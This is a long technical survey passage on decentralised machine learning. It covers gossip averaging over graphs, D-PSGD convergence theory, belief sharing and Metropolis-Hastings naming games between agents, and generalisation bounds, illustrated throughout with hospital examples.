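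If the participants' data are similar, judging a graph by its gap is too pessimistic. Their models then differ mainly because each round uses a random batch of records, and this random error spreads over all the patterns of disagreement, most of which fade quickly. Takezawa and colleagues show that, for this part of the error, the average of λ²/(1 − λ²) over all the patterns can replace a worst-case term based on the gap. For a ring of 100 participants, that reduces the term from about 379 to about 12. This helps explain why experiments with similar data have repeatedly found that the choice of graph makes little difference. When the data differ between participants, their guarantee still depends on the gap.

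### Better graphs and random partners

Links that cross the network make agreement much faster. The table below compares four graphs of 100 participants, in which each participant gives equal weight to its own model and to each model it receives. In a torus, the participants form a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges are joined, so each has four neighbours. In the exponential graph that Ying and colleagues studied, the participants are arranged in a circle, and each exchanges models with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places away in one direction. In a complete graph, all participants are neighbours.

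| Graph | Models sent per round by each participant | Spectral gap | Rounds to reduce disagreement tenfold | Models sent in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.0013 | about 1,750 | about 3,500 |
| Torus | 4 | 0.076 | about 29 | about 116 |
| Exponential | 7 | 0.25 | about 8 | about 56 |
| Complete | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

The ring requires the least communication per round but by far the most overall. The complete graph reaches the exact average in one round, but Gabrielli and colleagues note that a fully connected network is no more scalable than a server. The difference between the ring and the exponential graph also grows with the number of participants. When that number doubles, the ring's spectral gap falls to about a quarter of its previous value, while the exponential graph's falls only from 2/8 to 2/9.

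*Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing*, a 2010 survey, relates averaging time to how long a walker must follow links at random before its position no longer depends on where it started. On a large ring the walker stays near the start for a long time, but with a few long links it can soon reach any part of the network.

Changing partners every round can help even more than adding partners. Ying and colleagues also analysed a version of the exponential graph in which each participant receives only one model per round, first from the participant one place away, then two places away, then four, and so on. With the starting numbers 12, 0, 0 and 0, the first round gives 6, 0, 0 and 6, and the second gives 3 to everyone. This method produces the exact average whenever the number of participants is a power of 2, so 1,024 participants need ten rounds. The analysis is meant for data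 centres, where one operator controls all the connections. A group without such an operator would have to agree on the numbering and the timetable.

Random partners require less planning. *A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) notes that machines reach agreement much faster if each averages with two random machines every round instead of the same two. The average of three numbers picked at random has about a third of the variance of a single one, so the squared disagreement falls to about a third of its previous value each round, however large the group. If 100 participants form a new ring in random order each round, reducing disagreement tenfold takes a little over four rounds on average. Each participant sends eight or ten models in that time, compared with thousands on a fixed ring.

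In *Epidemic Learning* (2023), each participant sends its model to a new random sample of the others in every round. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method converged 1.7 times as fast as the methods the paper compared it with. In one version, every participant sends and receives the same number of models, which requires some coordination. In the other, each participant picks recipients independently, so some receive more models than others.

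### Gossip learning

Basic D-PSGD proceeds in rounds, and all participants must finish one round before the next can start. Gossip learning drops this requirement, since each participant sends its model to a random peer at regular intervals by its own clock. Whenever a participant receives a model, it merges that model with its own and trains the result on its own records.

In the simplest version, the arriving model replaces the local one, so each model wanders from participant to participant and learns a little from each. Hegedűs and colleagues usually get better results by averaging the two models, with weights based on their ages. A model's age is roughly the number of examples it has learned from. If the local model has age *t* and the arriving model has age *t<sub>r</sub>*, the merged model is

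$$w\leftarrow\frac{t}{t+t_r}\,w+\frac{t_r}{t+t_r}\,w_r$$

Suppose a hospital's own parameter is 4, with an age of 300, and it receives an 8 with an age of 100. Weighted by age, the merged parameter is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The merged model keeps the larger age, 300, and one pass over the hospital's 100 records raises it to 400. Models with higher ages also take shorter gradient steps. Weighting by age helps when phones come and go, because a phone that has been offline for hours returns with an outdated model, which the others give less weight.

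Merging in one direction can change the total. If a participant with 12 sends its model to one with 0, and both models have the same age, the recipient moves to 6 while the sender stays at 12, so the total rises from 12 to 18. If the other participant had sent its model instead, the total would have fallen to 6. With random peers both events are equally likely, so the errors cancel on average, but any single run can drift away from the true average. Training then pulls the models back toward values that fit the data.

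Ormándi and colleagues also averaged models so that their predictions would be combined as a vote. A linear model multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results, so averaging the parameters of several such models gives exactly the average of their predictions. A merged model therefore acts as a weighted vote among its ancestors, yet it takes no more data to send than a single model. The number of ancestors can double with each merge, so after ten cycles a model may combine the influence of about a thousand others. In simulations on three datasets, the better of two merging methods came close, with some delay, to an impractical ideal in which the same number of independently trained models vote on every prediction. For neural networks, averaging parameters is not equivalent to averaging predictions, because the predictions are not linear in the parameters.

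Ormándi and colleagues let participants pick random peers without a central list by attaching a few dozen network addresses to each model message. Participants keep passing on random selections of the addresses they have received, so each one always has a fresh sample of the others.

### When no common model forms

Averaging cannot bring together groups that have no link between them. If A and B exchange numbers only with each other, and C and D do the same, the spectral gap is zero, and the first pair settles on 6 and the second on 0. Neither pair can detect the problem from its own messages, because its two members agree. With a single link between them, two large groups will eventually agree, but the gap remains small and they may hold noticeably different models for a long time.

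Agreement can also fail on a connected graph. If the four participants on the ring average their neighbours' numbers but leave out their own, the numbers go from 12, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 6, 0, 6, then to 6, 0, 6, 0, and alternate between the last two sets forever. Liu and colleagues prevent this by requiring every participant to give its own model some weight.

Lost messages unbalance the weights. If A's first message to B goes missing and B averages the two numbers it has, the ring holds 4, 0, 0 and 4 after the first round. The total is now 8, so the participants will agree on 2, and later rounds of averaging will not correct the mistake.

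Some links work in only one direction, as when one device can reach another but gets no reply. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) note that it may then be impossible to make both rows and columns sum to 1. A method called push-sum avoids this requirement. Each participant divides its number among those it can reach, including itself, and does the same with a second number, which starts at 1 for everyone. Unequal links distort both numbers equally, so the first divided by the second still approaches the true average.

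Most of these problems have technical solutions, but they limit participants' freedom to choose their contacts. Hospitals that choose partners they already know will probably form regional clusters with few links between them, which gives the graph a small spectral gap. Choosing partners at random mixes the models far better, but requires hospitals to exchange models with institutions they did not choose. Pasquini and colleagues note that research on good graphs has been mostly theoretical and offers little guidance on how to enforce one in a working system. A group without a coordinator would have to agree on the graph beforehand and trust its members to keep to it.

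## The case for exchanging beliefs instead of parameters

Coordinators and neighbours both combine local models by averaging their parameters, so the models need the same architecture and usually the same starting point. Advocates of belief sharing propose that participants keep their own models and, instead of parameters, share the conclusions they draw from them about something they can all observe. A belief here is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, such as a 75% chance that a predator is on the left and a 25% chance that it is on the right.

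Suppose two lookouts start out thinking the predator is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The first then sees something that is three times as likely if the predator is on the left than if it is on the right, and the second sees something that is twice as likely. If the observations are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, and 3 × 2 gives 6 to 1, or about 86% for the left. Averaging the two lookouts' probabilities, 75% and 67%, would give 71%, so the second lookout's evidence would lower the group's confidence in the left even though it favors the left.

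Combining beliefs gives an answer only for the case in question, whereas participants can apply an averaged model to any new case. Their own models improve only if they also learn from the beliefs they receive.

### Three lookouts

Friston and colleagues base their simulations on active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives, learns and acts to minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy is low when the agent's model of the world explains its observations accurately and without needless complexity.

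Three simulated agents sit back to back. Each sees about a third of the horizon and can turn its gaze a little to either side. A visitor occupies one of nine locations around them and may stand still or circle the group. The agents cannot see motion, so they must infer it from successive positions. They can tell a friend from a predator only at close range. At every time step, each agent broadcasts its beliefs about where the visitor is, how close it is and whether it is friendly.

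A message contains the whole distribution, so a confident agent sways the others and an uncertain one hardly affects them. If *p<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the probability that agent *n* would give location *x* on its own, and *b<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) is the probability that agent *m* broadcasts, agent *n*'s new belief is

$$b_n(x)\;\propto\;p_n(x)\prod_{m\neq n}b_m(x)$$

This is the lookouts' multiplication, extended to more agents and more locations.

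In the episode that Friston and colleagues present in detail, the visitor starts in front of the first agent and moves clockwise. With communication, the third agent works out the visitor's location by the third time step, instead of staying uncertain until the visitor comes into view at the fifth. The first agent, which can see the visitor from the start, does slightly worse with communication at one step, apparently because the others distract it.

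### Learning from what others say

These agents shared a language from the start. In further simulations, Friston and colleagues tested whether agents could learn one. Each agent keeps a table that counts how often a word has accompanied a state of the world. A "child" with a blank table, which saw and heard the same things as its parent, learned almost the whole language in 32 episodes. The researchers then replaced the parents with children one at a time. After four generations the language was nearly unchanged, although no child had received a copy of its parent's table.

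Three agents with random tables also developed a common language. Their tables were almost identical after about 128 episodes. The words had different meanings from those in the first simulation, and the agents ended up using one word for two adjacent locations.

The last simulation comes closest to joint training. A novice understood the language but had not learned to interpret what it saw. When it could hear two experienced agents, its judgements became as good as theirs within about 64 episodes, but without hearing them it still lacked the skill after 512. The novice learned a working model from the other agents' beliefs, without receiving any of their parameters.

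In their closing discussion, Friston and colleagues call exchanging beliefs "a more liberal notion of federated learning". Participants in ordinary federated learning send noisy gradients, while these agents send complete beliefs, and in principle only when the information is useful. They also suggest that agents could develop a private code, and could achieve differential privacy by sending total counts instead of single observations.

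The simulations do not test these advantages, because the agents broadcast constantly and are never compared with agents that exchange gradients. Totals alone also do not provide differential privacy, which requires added noise. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that distorted messages could prevent a shared model from forming, and that each agent may settle on its own best explanation while the group misses a better one.

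### The naming game

Friston's agents all start with the same model of the world, whereas Tadahiro Taniguchi and other researchers in Japan study agents that have only an object in common. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two agents look at one object from different angles. Each knows that the other is looking at it, which is called joint attention. Each forms a private impression of the object and sorts it into its own categories.

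The speaker proposes a name, picking at random in proportion to how probable it finds each one. The listener then asks how likely its own impression, *z*, would be under the proposed name and under the name it currently uses. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$r=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z\mid w_{\text{new}})}{P(z\mid w_{\text{current}})}\right)$$

If the likelihood is 0.6 under the new name and 0.8 under the current one, the listener accepts the new name with probability 0.75. It always accepts a name that fits at least as well as its current one, and neither agent ever learns whether a name was "correct". After the agents go through all the objects, the listener adjusts its categories to the names it now holds, and the two swap roles.

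This rule gives the same answer as a central computer with access to both agents' impressions. Suppose the listener's likelihoods are 0.6 for "cup" and 0.8 for "bowl", and the speaker finds "cup" twice as probable as "bowl". With no initial preference between the names, a central computer would compare 2 × 0.6 with 1 × 0.8, which gives odds of 3 to 2, or 60% for "cup".

In the game, a listener that holds "bowl" hears "cup" two-thirds of the time and accepts it with probability 0.75, so it switches half the time. A listener that holds "cup" hears "bowl" one-third of the time and always accepts it. Switches in the two directions balance when the listener holds "cup" 60% of the time. The agents reach the central answer without the speaker revealing its probabilities or the listener revealing its likelihoods.

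Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the whole game, including category learning, is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. The game is equivalent to centralised Bayesian inference only if both agents attend to the same object and follow the rule exactly. The equivalence holds only over many rounds, and a single name is one random draw from the central distribution. Agents built from neural networks can only approximate some of the steps.

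*From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) adds that the formula for the central answer assumes the agents' impressions and categories stay fixed while they exchange names. The paper also examines the assumption that the two agents' impressions are independent once the name is known. Two people who look at the same chipped cup may both see the chip, which the word "cup" does not convey. The game's model ignores this remaining link between their impressions, so it only approximates what the two people could infer together.

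The 2023 experiments used handwritten digits and photographs of fruit, and the second agent saw a rotated copy of each image. The table gives two scores. One measures how well each agent's categories match the true ones, and the other measures how often the two agents use the same name. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

| | Digits: categories (A, B) | Digits: shared names | Fruit: categories (A, B) | Fruit: shared names |
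|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Listener accepts every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Central inference | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The game came close to central inference on both sets of images. On the fruit images, agents that accepted every name did worse than agents that never communicated, because they also adopted their partner's mistakes. The listener's ability to reject names therefore matters as much as the exchange itself. But the difference between a photograph and its rotated copy is much smaller than the difference between two hospitals' scanners.

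Taniguchi and colleagues generalize from the game to what they call the collective predictive coding hypothesis. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain forms representations to predict its sensory input. They propose that a society does something similar through language, as members with partial views of the same world settle on words that help them predict it. The simulations show that this could work but provide little evidence about whether human languages arose this way.

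### More agents and longer messages

The original game has two players. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) adds others one at a time. Two agents play for a while, then propose a name to a third, which accepts or rejects it by the usual rule. The three together can then propose a name to a fourth. Inukai and colleagues prove that this approaches the central answer as the number of rounds at each level grows without limit. However, the number of exchanges rises exponentially with the number of agents. With ten rounds at each level, four agents need on the order of 1,000 exchanges per object, and ten agents need a billion.

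A shortcut with one round at each level makes the amount of computation proportional to the number of agents. In a test with four agents, each unable to tell two of the five categories apart on its own, the names agreed with those from central inference by 96% under the full method and by more than 90% under the shortcut. In a separate timing test, the shortcut took 77 seconds, while a version with four rounds at each level took 3,178 seconds.

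The benefit was smaller on photographs of household objects, which each agent saw from a different side. Category scores were 0.59 to 0.61 with the full game and 0.50 to 0.55 without communication. Agents that accepted every name agreed perfectly with one another but had the lowest score, 0.47, so agreement within a group is poor evidence that the group is right.

*Atom as an Agent* (Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2026) adapts the game to a graph of neighbours. Each atom in a simple model of a magnet is an agent that observes only its own spin, and the atoms next to it judge its proposals. Starting from random weights, the atoms learned the common pattern that physicists use to describe a magnet as a whole. Most of the paper's other results come from a centralised version.

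Messages can also be sentences. *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game* (Matsui, Yamaki et al., 2025) used two vision-language models, which produce text from images. One had learned from captions that people wrote for a research dataset, the other from text attached to pictures on the web. The models took turns captioning images and accepting or rejecting each other's captions, then trained on the captions they had accepted. This training also included examples from the models' original training data, to keep them from forgetting what they had learned.

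Matsui and colleagues chose this method because it can combine models that are too different to average. Over 30 rounds, the captions came to fit both models' representations of the images better. When each model was tested on images from its partner's dataset, the game gave the best results on measures of how well a caption fits its image. On measures of similarity to the dataset's own captions, a model did better if it trained on all of its partner's captions. The acceptance rule for captions is an approximation, so the proof for the naming game does not apply exactly.

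Nguyen, Taniguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SimSiam Naming Game* that learning is also slow with complex images, because listeners often reject most proposals when their impressions have many dimensions. Their alternative replaces the accept-or-reject step with gradient updates that align the two agents' representations. It produced more informative messages than the original game on two standard image collections, but it gives up the sampling procedure on which the original proof depends. Shared messages might also suit one agent better than the other when the two process images differently, a possibility that *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) investigates.

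### When local exchange recovers the central answer

A group can sometimes work out something that none of its members could alone. If one agent knows that two numbers add up to 10 and another knows that they differ by 4, neither can name the larger number, but together they can deduce that it is 7. In *Mesh Inference*, Hongwei Xu (2026) asks when agents can reach such conclusions by exchanging messages only with their neighbours. Xu is affiliated with SYM.BOT, a company developing such systems.

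In Xu's model, each agent repeatedly adjusts its estimate to fit both its own data and the messages it accepts from neighbours. The agents never transmit their parameters, gradients or internal states. Xu proves that the process always settles on a single answer. Xu also proves that this answer equals the central one if the agents' observations together contain enough information to determine it, and if every necessary piece can travel from an agent that observed it to the agent that needs it.

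The second condition requires agents to pass on information they received from others. Suppose three agents are connected in a chain, and only the first observes a fact that the third needs. If the middle agent uses the fact but does not forward it, the third never learns it, even though all the connections work. However, a forwarded fact may come back around a loop and look like new evidence. Each message therefore carries a record of the observations behind it, and agents count each observation only once. In a simulated ring without this record, the number of forwarded messages doubled every round.

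Xu tested the method with 20 simulated agents that had to estimate six unknown quantities. Each agent's own observations could determine only two dimensions of the problem. The average error was 0.041, the same as for a central solver with all the data. Agents working alone had an error of 0.805.

Exchanging beliefs is slower than using a central solver, which needs only one round. The time required grows with the square of the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart. Doubling the diameter makes the wait about four times as long, as it does for averaging on a large ring. Xu describes another way of passing messages that would make the time proportional to the diameter, but it is exact only on networks without loops.

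The proof covers only linear-Gaussian problems, in which each observation is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities plus noise that follows a bell curve. Neural networks are not like this. Xu leaves open whether a group of more complex models would derive a better answer or "a confident error". All the experiments use artificial data, so the work is better evidence for the mathematics than for any product.

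### Common ground and repeated beliefs

As Friston and colleagues acknowledge, agents can exchange beliefs only if they have something in common to hold beliefs about. Even the agents that developed their own language already divided the world into the same locations, distances and dispositions, and lacked only words for them. The naming game doesn't require common categories, but both agents must look at the same object and know that they are doing so.

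This is a serious limitation for the three hospitals, which have different patients. Hospital A cannot accept or reject a label for a scan it has never seen. The hospitals would need a set of scans that all of them are allowed to see, as they would for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Repeated beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose both lookouts have heard the same rumour, which makes the left four times as likely as the right. Combining the rumour with their observations should give odds of 4 × 3 × 2, or 24 to 1. But the first lookout reports 12 to 1 and the second 8 to 1. Multiplying these gives 96 to 1, because it counts the rumour twice.

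Friston's agents do not receive their own broadcasts, which prevents them from immediately counting their own beliefs twice. But the other agents absorb those beliefs and broadcast them again at the next step. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) shows the problems this can cause. Tim Verbelen co-wrote both this paper and Friston's.

Çatal and colleagues simulated agents that search for an object on a network of locations. In one run, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at one of two places, and the researchers restricted their movements so that they could gather no new evidence about it. The agents still became increasingly certain, which the researchers compare to an echo chamber. If two agents each hold odds of 2 to 1 and repeatedly multiply their odds by the other's, both reach 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

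Averaging parameters does not have this effect, because the average of identical values is that same value. Agents could likewise average the logarithms of their odds, but then they would not add up independent evidence. The lookouts' odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 would become about 2.4 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

In another run, four agents began with a strong but false belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and did not see it, yet none could rule the location out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the agents trusted the others' messages over their own observations. Their sensors were right 80% of the time, so one look at an empty location should cut the odds that the object is there to a quarter of their previous value. If there were only two possible locations and three other agents each reported odds of 9 to 1 for the wrong one, their messages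 would together multiply the odds for that location by 729.

Çatal and colleagues propose that agents share likelihoods, meaning how strongly the latest observation supports each possibility, and keep their earlier beliefs to themselves. The lookouts would then report 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and each would apply the rumour once. The researchers repeated the two runs they had set up to produce an echo chamber and self-doubt, and with this rule both problems disappeared. In a broader test with every combination of starting positions and object locations, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared full beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate.

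It also assumes that each observation reaches an agent only once. In a graph where A tells B and C, and both tell D, A's observation reaches D twice. D can avoid counting it twice only if the messages show where it came from, as they do in Xu's design.

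## Whether neighbours reach as good a model as a server

A server gives every participant the same model after each round, whereas neighbours only bring their models closer together. This difference may only slow peer-to-peer learning, in which case enough extra rounds will make up for it, or it may leave the final model worse however long the group trains. Researchers have published theorems supporting each view, partly because some study how well a model fits the training data and others study how well it handles new data.

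### How D-PSGD can catch up

Lian and colleagues supported the first view in 2017. They proved that D-PSGD eventually makes as much progress per round as training with a server. For *n* participants and *T* rounds, they showed that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\bar w^{t})\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{8(f_0-f^*)L}{T}+\frac{(8f_0-8f^*+4L)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{nT}}$$

Here *w̄<sup>t</sup>* is the average of all the local models after round *t*. The left-hand side is the squared gradient of the common objective at that average, so it approaches zero as training approaches a flat point. The loss starts at *f*<sub>0</sub> and cannot fall below *f*\*. *L* limits how sharply gradients can change, and σ measures the noise from random batches.

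A server that averages everyone's gradients achieves the same rate. In a long run, the term with √(*nT*) matters most. Quadrupling either the number of rounds *T* or the number of participants *n* halves this term, so extra participants speed up training in proportion to their number.

The graph determines how large *T* must be before the formula holds, although it does not appear in the formula itself. On a ring, *T* must grow with the ninth power of the number of participants if they all draw on the same data, and with the thirteenth power if their data differ. Doubling the number of participants multiplies the required number of rounds by 512 in the first case and by about 8,000 in the second.

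These requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and in practice far fewer rounds were enough. Lian and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 4, 8 and 16 machines in a ring, adding a few long links for the largest group. The test errors were 7.15%, 7.46% and 7.35%, compared with the 7.51% reported by the network's inventors. This is good evidence that averaging among neighbours need not harm a model, at least for a few machines in one cluster. However, the researchers tested the average of all the machines' models, and a group of hospitals would need an extra step at the end to compute that average.

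### Noise, disagreement and the starting point

Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, analysed servers, fixed graphs and changing graphs together. Their clearest result is for losses shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Without constants, logarithms and the curvature of the bowl, the error after *T* gradient steps is at most about

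$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2\zeta^2+\tau p\,\sigma^2}{p^2T^2}}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac{\tau R_0^2}{p}\,e^{-pT/\tau}}_{\text{starting point}}$$

The noise term comes from random batches and is the same with or without a server. It shrinks as more participants join because their random errors partly cancel.

The disagreement term reflects the differences between local models. It contains ζ², which measures heterogeneity as the average of the participants' squared gradients at the best global model. For the three hospitals whose patients stayed 2, 4 and 6 days, the gradients at *w* = 4 are 4, 0 and −4, so ζ² is about 10.7. The share of the squared disagreement that one round of averaging removes is *p*, which equals 1 for a server and about 0.04 for a ring of 25, and τ is the number of gradient steps between rounds.

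The last term depends on *R*<sub>0</sub>, the distance between the starting model and the best one, and soon becomes negligible.

The disagreement term shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*², faster than the noise term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. Suppose 25 participants form a ring, average after every step, and have σ² = ζ² = 1. Disagreement then contributes about 16 times as much error as noise after 1,000 steps, but about a sixth as much after 100,000. The two are equal after roughly 16,000 steps, or after 625 if all participants have the same kind of data.

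So the graph's effect fades because noise, which affects a server equally, becomes the main obstacle. Large batches reduce the noise, so the graph matters for longer. Koloskova and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where 25 participants fitted 50 parameters on a ring, a torus or a complete graph. With a lot of noise, neither the graph nor heterogeneity changed the number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Without noise, the ring took longer than the torus by roughly the ratio of their values of *p*, and ten times as much heterogeneity (ζ²) required about three times as many steps.

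The formula also depends on *p* and τ only through their ratio. A ring of 100 participants that averages after every step has a *p* of about 0.0026. Up to constants, it therefore has the same guarantee as a server that averages after about 380 local steps. Federated averaging can suffer from the same problem as a sparse graph if participants take too many local steps between averages.

A better proof cannot remove the effect of heterogeneity. Koloskova and colleagues constructed noiseless problems on which this method, with any fixed graph except a complete one, needs a number of steps proportional to ζ(1 − *p*)/(*p*√ε) to reach an error of ε. A hundredfold smaller error thus takes ten times as many steps. Heterogeneity does not permanently limit the accuracy the group can reach, but it causes a longer delay when the group wants more accuracy.

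All these guarantees assume that the gradients change smoothly, that noise and heterogeneity are bounded, that the mixing weights are balanced, and that the step size suits the target accuracy. For neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, the theorems guarantee only a point where the gradient is near zero, which may or may not be a good model. They also cover only the fit to the training data, and they apply to the average of the local models rather than to each participant's own model.

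### How different data pull the models apart

An example with two hospitals shows how heterogeneous data cause drift. Suppose hospitals A and B predict a patient's stay in days as *w* times a severity score. Every patient at A has a score of 1 and stayed 2 days, so *w* = 2 fits A's records best. Every patient at B has a score of 2 and stayed 14 days, so *w* = 7 fits B's best. The squared-error losses are (*w* − 2)² and (2*w* − 14)². Their average is smallest at *w* = 6, which is closer to B's value because B's loss rises four times as steeply.

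Between 2 and 7, A's gradient pulls the model down and B's pulls it up. If the server averages after every step, the two pulls balance at exactly 6. If each hospital instead takes 20 steps of length 0.05 before the server averages, A gets most of the way to 2 and B practically reaches 7. The result then settles at 4.66, because averaging the end points doesn't account for how steep each loss is.

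Suppose there is no server and each hospital runs D-PSGD, with a weight of 3/4 on its own model and 1/4 on the other's. The table shows where each arrangement converges.

| | Step length 0.05 | Step length 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Server, averaging after every step | 6 | 6 |
| Server, averaging after 5 steps | 5.46 | 5.95 |
| Server, averaging after 20 steps | 4.66 | 5.77 |
| Neighbours: A's model | 5.03 | 5.88 |
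| Neighbours: B's model | 6.24 | 6.03 |
| Neighbours: average of the two | 5.64 | 5.95 |

Drift causes error in both arrangements because each hospital follows its own gradient, computed at a different model. Shorter steps reduce the error but slow training. The three hospitals in the earlier line kept exactly the right average only because their losses were equally steep.

### What experiments with different graphs found

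*How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026) also reports that, in experiments with learning systems, the results depended on the size of the network and how well connected each participant was, but mainly when the participants' data differed. The paper attributes this partly to the graph's effect on how much each participant's information counts while the models converge, as well as on how fast it spreads. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, its place in the graph could therefore affect how soon the others learn to recognise the disease.

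Peer-to-peer learning can sometimes do better than a server. *Accelerating Optimization and Machine Learning through Decentralization* (2026) reports an experiment that divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits among five devices. The peer-to-peer method improved training loss, training accuracy and test accuracy faster than central gradient descent. But the central method was plain gradient descent on the entire dataset at every step, whereas real systems usually use small random batches and better optimisers. The experiment therefore shows that dividing the data can help, but it doesn't show that peer-to-peer learning would beat a well-tuned server.

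### Performance on new data

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new patients. Theorists often study this risk through stability, or how little the trained model changes when someone replaces a single record. A stable method cannot depend much on the peculiarities of its training data. Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave the first such guarantees for peer-to-peer training and concluded that removing the server makes training less stable. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) gives a newer bound for convex losses. Collecting more records shrinks all of this bound except a separate term for the graph.

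These results seem to suggest that the loss is lasting, but they are upper bounds on the error, and a method with a higher bound does not necessarily have a larger error.

The same difficulty affects an attempt to close the gap by averaging several times after each gradient step. In *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that extra averaging reduces disagreement exponentially, as it did for the four numbers on the ring. In their experiments, replacing one record changed the model about half as much with five rounds of averaging as with one.

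They also conclude that peer-to-peer training would do worse than a server on new data even with unlimited averaging. Their bound for a server is inversely proportional to the number of participants, while their bound for neighbours falls only with a small power of that number. If that power is a quarter, 50 participants reduce the server's bound by a factor of 50 and the neighbours' bound by a factor of about 2.7.

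This does not establish a real gap, because after unlimited averaging on a connected graph, every participant holds the exact average, which is what the server would have sent back. The two procedures are then identical and produce equally good models, so the remaining difference is in the proofs. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the updates become the same but maintain that the final bounds still differ. Their proof also relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat points with a high loss and which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

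In a further experiment, 50 participants in a ring trained a small network on CIFAR-10. The result was clearly worse than central training, even with 20 rounds of averaging per step. But the farthest participant in this ring is 25 links away, so its latest update cannot arrive in 20 rounds. If each participant gives equal weight to its own model and its two neighbours' models, the pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly still has 90% of its original size after 20 rounds, and reducing it tenfold would take about 440 rounds. The experiment therefore shows that 20 rounds are too few on this graph. A denser graph would have been a fairer test of whether averaging can close the gap.

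More averaging did not always help. In a test on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 categories, ten rounds of averaging instead of one raised accuracy from 16.1% to 19.0% when each gradient used 16 images. With 64 images per gradient, accuracy fell from 28.4% to 27.4%. The differences are small, and the results come from early in training, after 300 communication rounds. They fit the idea that extra averaging helps most when gradients are noisy, but a group should not expect it to replace better local training.

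### Averaging or joint optimisation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that the training procedure matters more than the graph. They distinguish separate aggregation, where participants train first and average their models afterwards, from joint optimisation, where each participant solves a local problem that already includes the requirement to agree with its neighbours.

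The two hospitals show why joint optimisation could help. At the best global model, *w* = 6, A's gradient is 8 and B's is −8. These cancel in a sum, but if either hospital resumed training alone, its model would move away from 6. Joint optimisation adds a correction to each hospital's problem and keeps adjusting it while the two models differ. The corrections stop changing once they push A's model up and B's down exactly as strongly as the hospitals' own data push the other way. Both models can then stay at 6 without the training steps having to keep shrinking. One well-known method of this kind is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), in which neighbours exchange auxiliary variables that encode the corrections.

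The procedures do differ in this way, but the difference does not depend on whether there is a server. D-PSGD, which has no server, trains and averages just as federated averaging does, and Li, Yu and colleagues classify both as separate aggregation. They also list several server-based methods under joint optimisation, including SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift.

| | Separate aggregation | Joint optimisation |
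|---|---|---|
| With a coordinator | Federated averaging | SCAFFOLD, FedSplit |
| Without a coordinator | D-PSGD | ADMM among neighbours |

They also show mathematically that both kinds of server-based training are special cases of training on a graph. A group can therefore choose the procedure and the topology independently. Their argument is most useful as a warning about experiments, because researchers who compare D-PSGD with SCAFFOLD cannot tell whether a gap comes from D-PSGD's lack of a server or its lack of SCAFFOLD's correction.

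Joint optimisation is not a proven remedy for neural networks either. The convergence theorem in the survey requires bowl-shaped losses. The survey also reports few studies that apply such methods to peer-to-peer learning, and describes this as the main gap in the field.

### Whether everyone needs the same model

So far the best model has meant the one that minimises the common objective, but a hospital may care only about its own patients. In the two-hospital example, the best global model predicts 6 days for A's patients, who stay 2, and 12 days for B's, who stay 14. The neighbours' models never fully agree, and when each hospital tests its own model on its own patients, the average loss is about 5.7, compared with 10 for the best global model. If each model has to predict stays for both hospitals' patients, A's has a loss of about 12.3 and B's about 10.1, so the global model is better.

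The same disagreement can count as a failure or an advantage, depending on the test. In this artificial case, each hospital would do best alone, because its records contain no noise and leave nothing to learn from others. Real hospitals have too few records for that, so personalised learning tries to give each one a model that uses the others' data but still suits its own patients. One common method penalises a local model for moving too far from a shared one. Personalisation can also be done with a server, so it is not in itself a reason to remove the server.

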